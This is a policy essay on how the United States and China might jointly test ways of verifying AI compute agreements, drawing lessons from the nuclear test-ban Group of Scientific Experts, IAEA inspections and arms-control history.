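A joint test could measure leakage by having each host secretly choose one of eight model sizes for every session, then having a team guess the size from all the inspectors' data. Random guessing would be right one time in eight. If the team were right half the time, the method would be revealing something about the model that the inspectors did not need.

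If 300 honest sessions produced no alarms, the organisers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the false alarm rate is below about 1 per cent. With 1,000 checks a day, that could still mean up to ten false alarms daily. To show a rate below 0.1 per cent, they would need about 3,000 honest sessions without an alarm, and they would have to vary the chips and software so that the sessions did not all test the same thing.

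The schedule should also include broken power meters, crashed servers and lost records. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the two sides must learn which faults typically cause false alarms and agree on how to investigate them, with the operator disclosing more at each stage until the cause is clear. Verification will not deter cheating if a government can dismiss every alarm as a technical fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if its rival treats every fault as cheating.

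Daley suggests agreeing beforehand on the kinds of cheating to test, disclosing who paid for the work and having independent teams repeat it. Participants could publish the error rates while keeping the most useful evasion methods confidential. He also wants short test cycles that participants can revise, because AI changes too quickly for tests held years apart. An exercise with H200 chips would have to be the first of a series, since its results might not hold for the next generation of chips or for new ways of training on H200s.

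## Proposals for an AI expert group and the limits of the comparison

No international body yet has the task of organising such an exercise. Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, comes closest to proposing an AI version of the Group. In August 2026 he argued that joint testing should build a shared technical baseline "before treaty positions harden", and he cited the Group as evidence that testing can come before political agreement. He also called the Group an imperfect model, because it needed two decades and worked within an existing arms control system.

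### Daley's argument

The agreement that Daley imagines would let the United States and China keep developing AI but prevent them from surprising each other. It appeals to governments only if they expect the race to continue without a decisive winner. A government that thinks a large enough lead would give it a lasting advantage has good reason to hide how far ahead it is. Daley accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, so his case for joint research depends on that interest already existing.

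Daley's main technical requirement is what he calls filterability, meaning that inspectors can get evidence of compliance without learning secrets. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, they might ask for lists of chips, records of network traffic and details of how the chips are connected. The same records could show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. Daley thinks a promise to ignore such information is not enough, and that the equipment itself should separate the evidence of compliance from the rest, as an information barrier does for a warhead. He says it is conjecture whether this can work for a whole AI monitoring system when a government is trying to defeat it.

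The Group's history offers little help with this problem. Its participants hardly faced it, because earthquake recordings reveal almost nothing about a country's industry or armed forces.

Daley wants government agencies, AI developers, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists to take part in the tests. The first rounds could be unofficial, or each country could run its own at the same time. National tests would be quicker to start, but the countries would need to agree on methods first. In 1959 American and Soviet scientists each fitted their own line to the data and could not agree on which was right.

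### Other proposals for starting early

Few other writers on AI refer to the Group. Amodo builds verification hardware and so has a commercial interest. It takes as its models the American research programme Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, neither of which needed a standing international group. Amodo also reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development.

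*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) also starts with a national programme. It proposes a verification project at a US Department of Energy laboratory, with help from Nvidia under a defence contract and possibly with similar projects abroad. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose twelve authors include Americans and Chinese, discusses how the two countries could together develop verification methods that both trust. It concludes that finding practical arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

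This work has received little money. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* found that most of the specific problems it lists had received little or no research by early 2025. The partial exceptions it named were $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025. Even by the lower estimate, Vela spent about $20 million a year on seismology in the 1960s, or roughly $200 million in today's money.

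### Baker's study of nuclear verification

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), written mainly under contract to OpenAI, makes an earlier and broader case for preparation. Baker considered a treaty that would limit the training of AI models on large numbers of specialised chips, with monitoring mechanisms built into the chips. The main obstacles to such a treaty were secrecy, cost, and the lack of legal authority and precedent. For each obstacle, Baker looked for a nuclear agreement that had overcome one at least as difficult.

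Baker concluded that all three would be manageable if governments prepared affordable methods of checking chips without exposing secrets. They would also need a first, incomplete verification system with enough legal flexibility for them to strengthen it when political conditions allowed.

The second recommendation draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspections at first covered only research and experimental reactors. During the 1960s they expanded to all nuclear facilities a state declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon, partly in buildings next to sites they had been visiting. Many states then accepted new rules that let the agency look for undeclared facilities too.

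Baker also found that the strongest verification system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only a few attempts to cheat under those systems are known. Another weakness is that Baker's method compares obstacles one at a time, using a different treaty for each, while an AI agreement would face them all at once.

Most of the incomplete systems Baker describes also grew under agreements already in force, which gave inspectors some authority from the start. The Group's third global test is a better precedent for building a system before a treaty, but participation was voluntary.

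### What exists in late 2026

Five features helped the Group build a system that governments could adopt, and no current AI body has all of them. The Group had an official mandate, included experts from rival states, ran its own experiments, shared the data, and lasted long enough to learn from its mistakes.

| Body | Official mandate | Rival states | Own experiments | Shared data | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
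| Group of Scientific Experts | Yes, from the Conference on Disarmament | Yes | Three global tests | Yes | 20 years, two chairmen |
| Network of government AI institutes | Yes, through national governments | No, China is absent | Joint tests of AI models | Methods and results | Since 2024 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Yes, from the General Assembly | Individuals, not states | No | Published research only | Three-year terms |
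| Official US-Chinese dialogue | Yes, from both governments | Yes | None announced | Incident warnings planned | Agreed in 2026 |
| Unofficial US-Chinese dialogues | No | Experts, not states | Rarely, if ever | Papers | Varies |

The network of institutes does the most practical work. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. They met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on good practice. Since late 2024 several institutes have also run joint exercises, testing the same AI models and comparing results, much as the Group's data centres compared their lists of earthquakes. But these exercises measure what a model can do or how it behaves, not whether a government has hidden a training run. Because China does not take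 part, they also cannot build trust between the two leading AI powers.

The General Assembly created the UN's scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess existing research but do not run tests, so the panel is more like a review committee than the Group. The separate UN Scientific Advisory Board has published a short brief on verification, but it does not run tests either.

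The official US-Chinese dialogue has the right participants. After a summit in September 2026, the two governments announced talks on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, the American one referring to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the next talks were still due that month. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

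Technical work could grow out of this dialogue. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists under a co-ordinating group. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) suggests starting smaller, such as by sharing ways to test whether a model could discover new pathogens or evade human control. Either plan would give specialists a reason to keep meeting, though neither is a joint test of verification.

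Experts in unofficial dialogues can discuss subjects that governments avoid. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) describes a dialogue in which American, Chinese, Indian and European experts spent nearly two years agreeing on a paper about how to test military AI. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that a separate group of American and Chinese security experts, whose work helps inform official talks, has urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with nuclear command networks.

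The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 with about thirty scientists, are the usual precedent for such meetings. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influencing several arms control treaties. But scientists at a conference cannot commit a government's data centres to a trial, which is why the Group's official mandate mattered.

### Can testing keep up with AI?

The Group's first two global tests were more than six years apart. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by the arms control researchers Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months. At that pace, AI would go through three to thirteen cycles between the two tests. By contrast, the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work.

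However, the Group was slow partly for political and organisational reasons. The American-Soviet experiment of 1988 took only nine months to prepare, and a few countries that already had suitable chips could probably repeat a five-week exercise every year.

Some results would also last longer than others. A new chip could change the power signature of training and make an old detection method useless, but inspectors would still count chips and seal equipment in much the same way. Harack and colleagues allowed for rapid progress in algorithms when they estimated that governments could verify rules on data centres within five years. That is much less time than the Group took, but governments would still have to start well before they needed the system.

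### Companies own the data centres

Governments could offer seismic stations to the Group because public institutions ran most of them. Companies own most of the large AI data centres, and Daley expects that developers, cloud providers and chip makers would have to carry out much of any agreement. Each of these companies has its own secrets and commercial interests. Hiring would also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

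Arms control has dealt with private companies before. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah owned by the company Hercules. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban as a model for involving industry.

According to Baker, countries without nuclear weapons worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered to accept inspections of their own commercial plants. An AI company might likewise object less to inspections if its foreign competitors had to accept them too.

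Rival companies appear willing to accept some scrutiny from each other. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models. But public models are much less sensitive than the research clusters that inspectors would want to see.

### Commercial and military secrets

Fear of exposing secrets has blocked verification before. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it might reveal companies' proprietary information. The difficulty is partly that the same equipment has civilian and military uses. A fermenter, in Daley's example, can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI data centre is easier to find than a fermenter, but it too may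 serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies at once.

Baker replies that states have let inspectors work very close to secrets when suitable precautions were in place. American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on missiles while soft covers hid the warheads' technical details. IAEA inspectors and cameras operate near sensitive centrifuge designs. Baker also quotes an IAEA report that the agency had handled large amounts of confidential inspection data since 1970 without a substantiated leak. The agency was reporting on its own record, but no government under inspection had complained of a leak.

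These precedents are less reassuring for digital records because a government can keep a warhead covered but cannot take back data that a rival has already copied. Using harmless programs in a first exercise would avoid this risk, but it would not answer the hardest question, which is whether the safeguards could protect a real secret.

### Little to see from outside

Norway could record Soviet nuclear tests without Soviet permission, but nobody can record another country's AI training in the same way. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably obtain detailed knowledge of each other's computing, so watching from outside is of limited use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI systems with the missiles covered by the 1987 missile treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from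 outside, so inspectors measured neutrons to tell them apart. No comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

That contrast is strongest for agreements about how AI systems behave. An agreement on computing would cover chips, cables and electricity, which inspectors can physically measure. The test-ban network also depended on countries agreeing to host stations.

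Even so, governments would have less independent evidence about AI than they had about nuclear tests. If China or the United States did not take part, an expert group could still develop instruments, but it could learn little about computing in that country. An agreement could at least forbid interference with outside observation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten treaty clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national monitoring, all in agreements between two countries.

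### A measure that goes out of date

A kiloton was the same amount of explosive energy in 1996 as in 1976, but training compute becomes a worse guide to capability as algorithms improve. Daley accepts that compute is only a temporary warning sign and expects inspectors to change what they monitor.

One alternative is to restrict research on better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers how inspectors might check compliance, given that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and few people can currently advance the most capable models. If AI systems take over more of the research, watching those people will reveal less. Inspectors would also have to examine ideas and experiments, which are even more sensitive than totals of chip use.

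Baker notes that the IAEA could adopt some improvements, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote. Changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer, and fewer countries have adopted them. An AI agreement could leave the technical methods, and perhaps the computing threshold, to a body that can revise them quickly.

An AI expert group that recommended a new compute threshold every year would have more political power than the Group of Scientific Experts had, because its recommendations would directly affect which models companies could build. The Group's mandate barred it from judging whether a monitoring system was adequate for a treaty, which made it easier for governments to take part. Governments might therefore want the AI experts to measure how compute relates to capability, and leave the threshold to a separate political committee.

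### No established forum

The Group reported to a permanent conference and kept working when the three-power talks collapsed in 1980. AI has no equivalent forum, and the older arms control system has weakened. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that year also ended without consensus on an outcome document.

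Research can begin without a forum, as Britain and Norway's joint work on warheads showed. Perry World House argues that concern about AI has already produced modest progress on nuclear risks outside traditional arms control. Two countries also need fewer formal institutions than a large group does. In the treaty database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, 95 per cent of the inspection arrangements in two-country agreements had the states inspect each other directly. The attempt to create a disarmament group through the UN took years, so a small American and Chinese team under the new dialogue could probably start sooner.

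It might also end sooner, because either government could stop the talks during a dispute over trade or Taiwan, and there would be no other members to continue them. An open-ended mandate and permanent technical staff would help, as would including a few other countries with their own test clusters. Those countries could keep the equipment running and preserve the results if one of the two main governments withdrew for a time.

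### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley's most serious warning is that technical progress can make an agreement less likely. A government that fears spying limits the data it provides, so its rival is less sure that it is complying. The rival then develops better tools for analysing the data. These may detect more cheating, but they also reveal more secrets, so the first government restricts its data further and the rival asks for more access.

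Some arguments for dialogue could reinforce this fear. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value AI safety talks for the insight they give into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese official could reasonably see that insight as a reason to say less.

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic, as are Harack and colleagues. Both cite the history of arms control as evidence that better verification can make new agreements possible. Harack and colleagues say, for example, that new ways of verifying missiles widened the political options before the 1987 treaty.

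Both views can be right. Suppose one government insists on a method that detects at least 95 per cent of hidden training runs, while the other rejects any method whose data would let its rival guess a model's size correctly more than 60 per cent of the time.

| Method | Hidden runs detected | Model size guessed correctly | Acceptable to both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90% | 50% | No, it misses too much |
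| More detailed data | 99% | 80% | No, it reveals too much |
| Filtered result only | 96% | 20% | Yes |

Research that produced only the second method would improve detection but would not bring an agreement closer. The third method would make an agreement possible. The country under inspection should therefore help choose which secrets the testers try to uncover.

Even with a good verification method, an agreement could face domestic opposition. Its opponents can treat every remaining way to cheat as proof that verification is impossible, and demand access that the other country is sure to refuse. Daley compares this with the dispute over decoupling. Decoupling was a real effect, but opponents of a test ban assumed the conditions most favourable to cheating.

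Such opponents could cite published error rates, which would show how large a training run inspectors might miss. But without tests, opponents could assume something much worse, as American officials did in 1959 when they greatly overestimated how many earthquakes would look like explosions. Daley wants governments to base any demand for more access on tested evidence. He expects this to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it, because some leakage is unavoidable.
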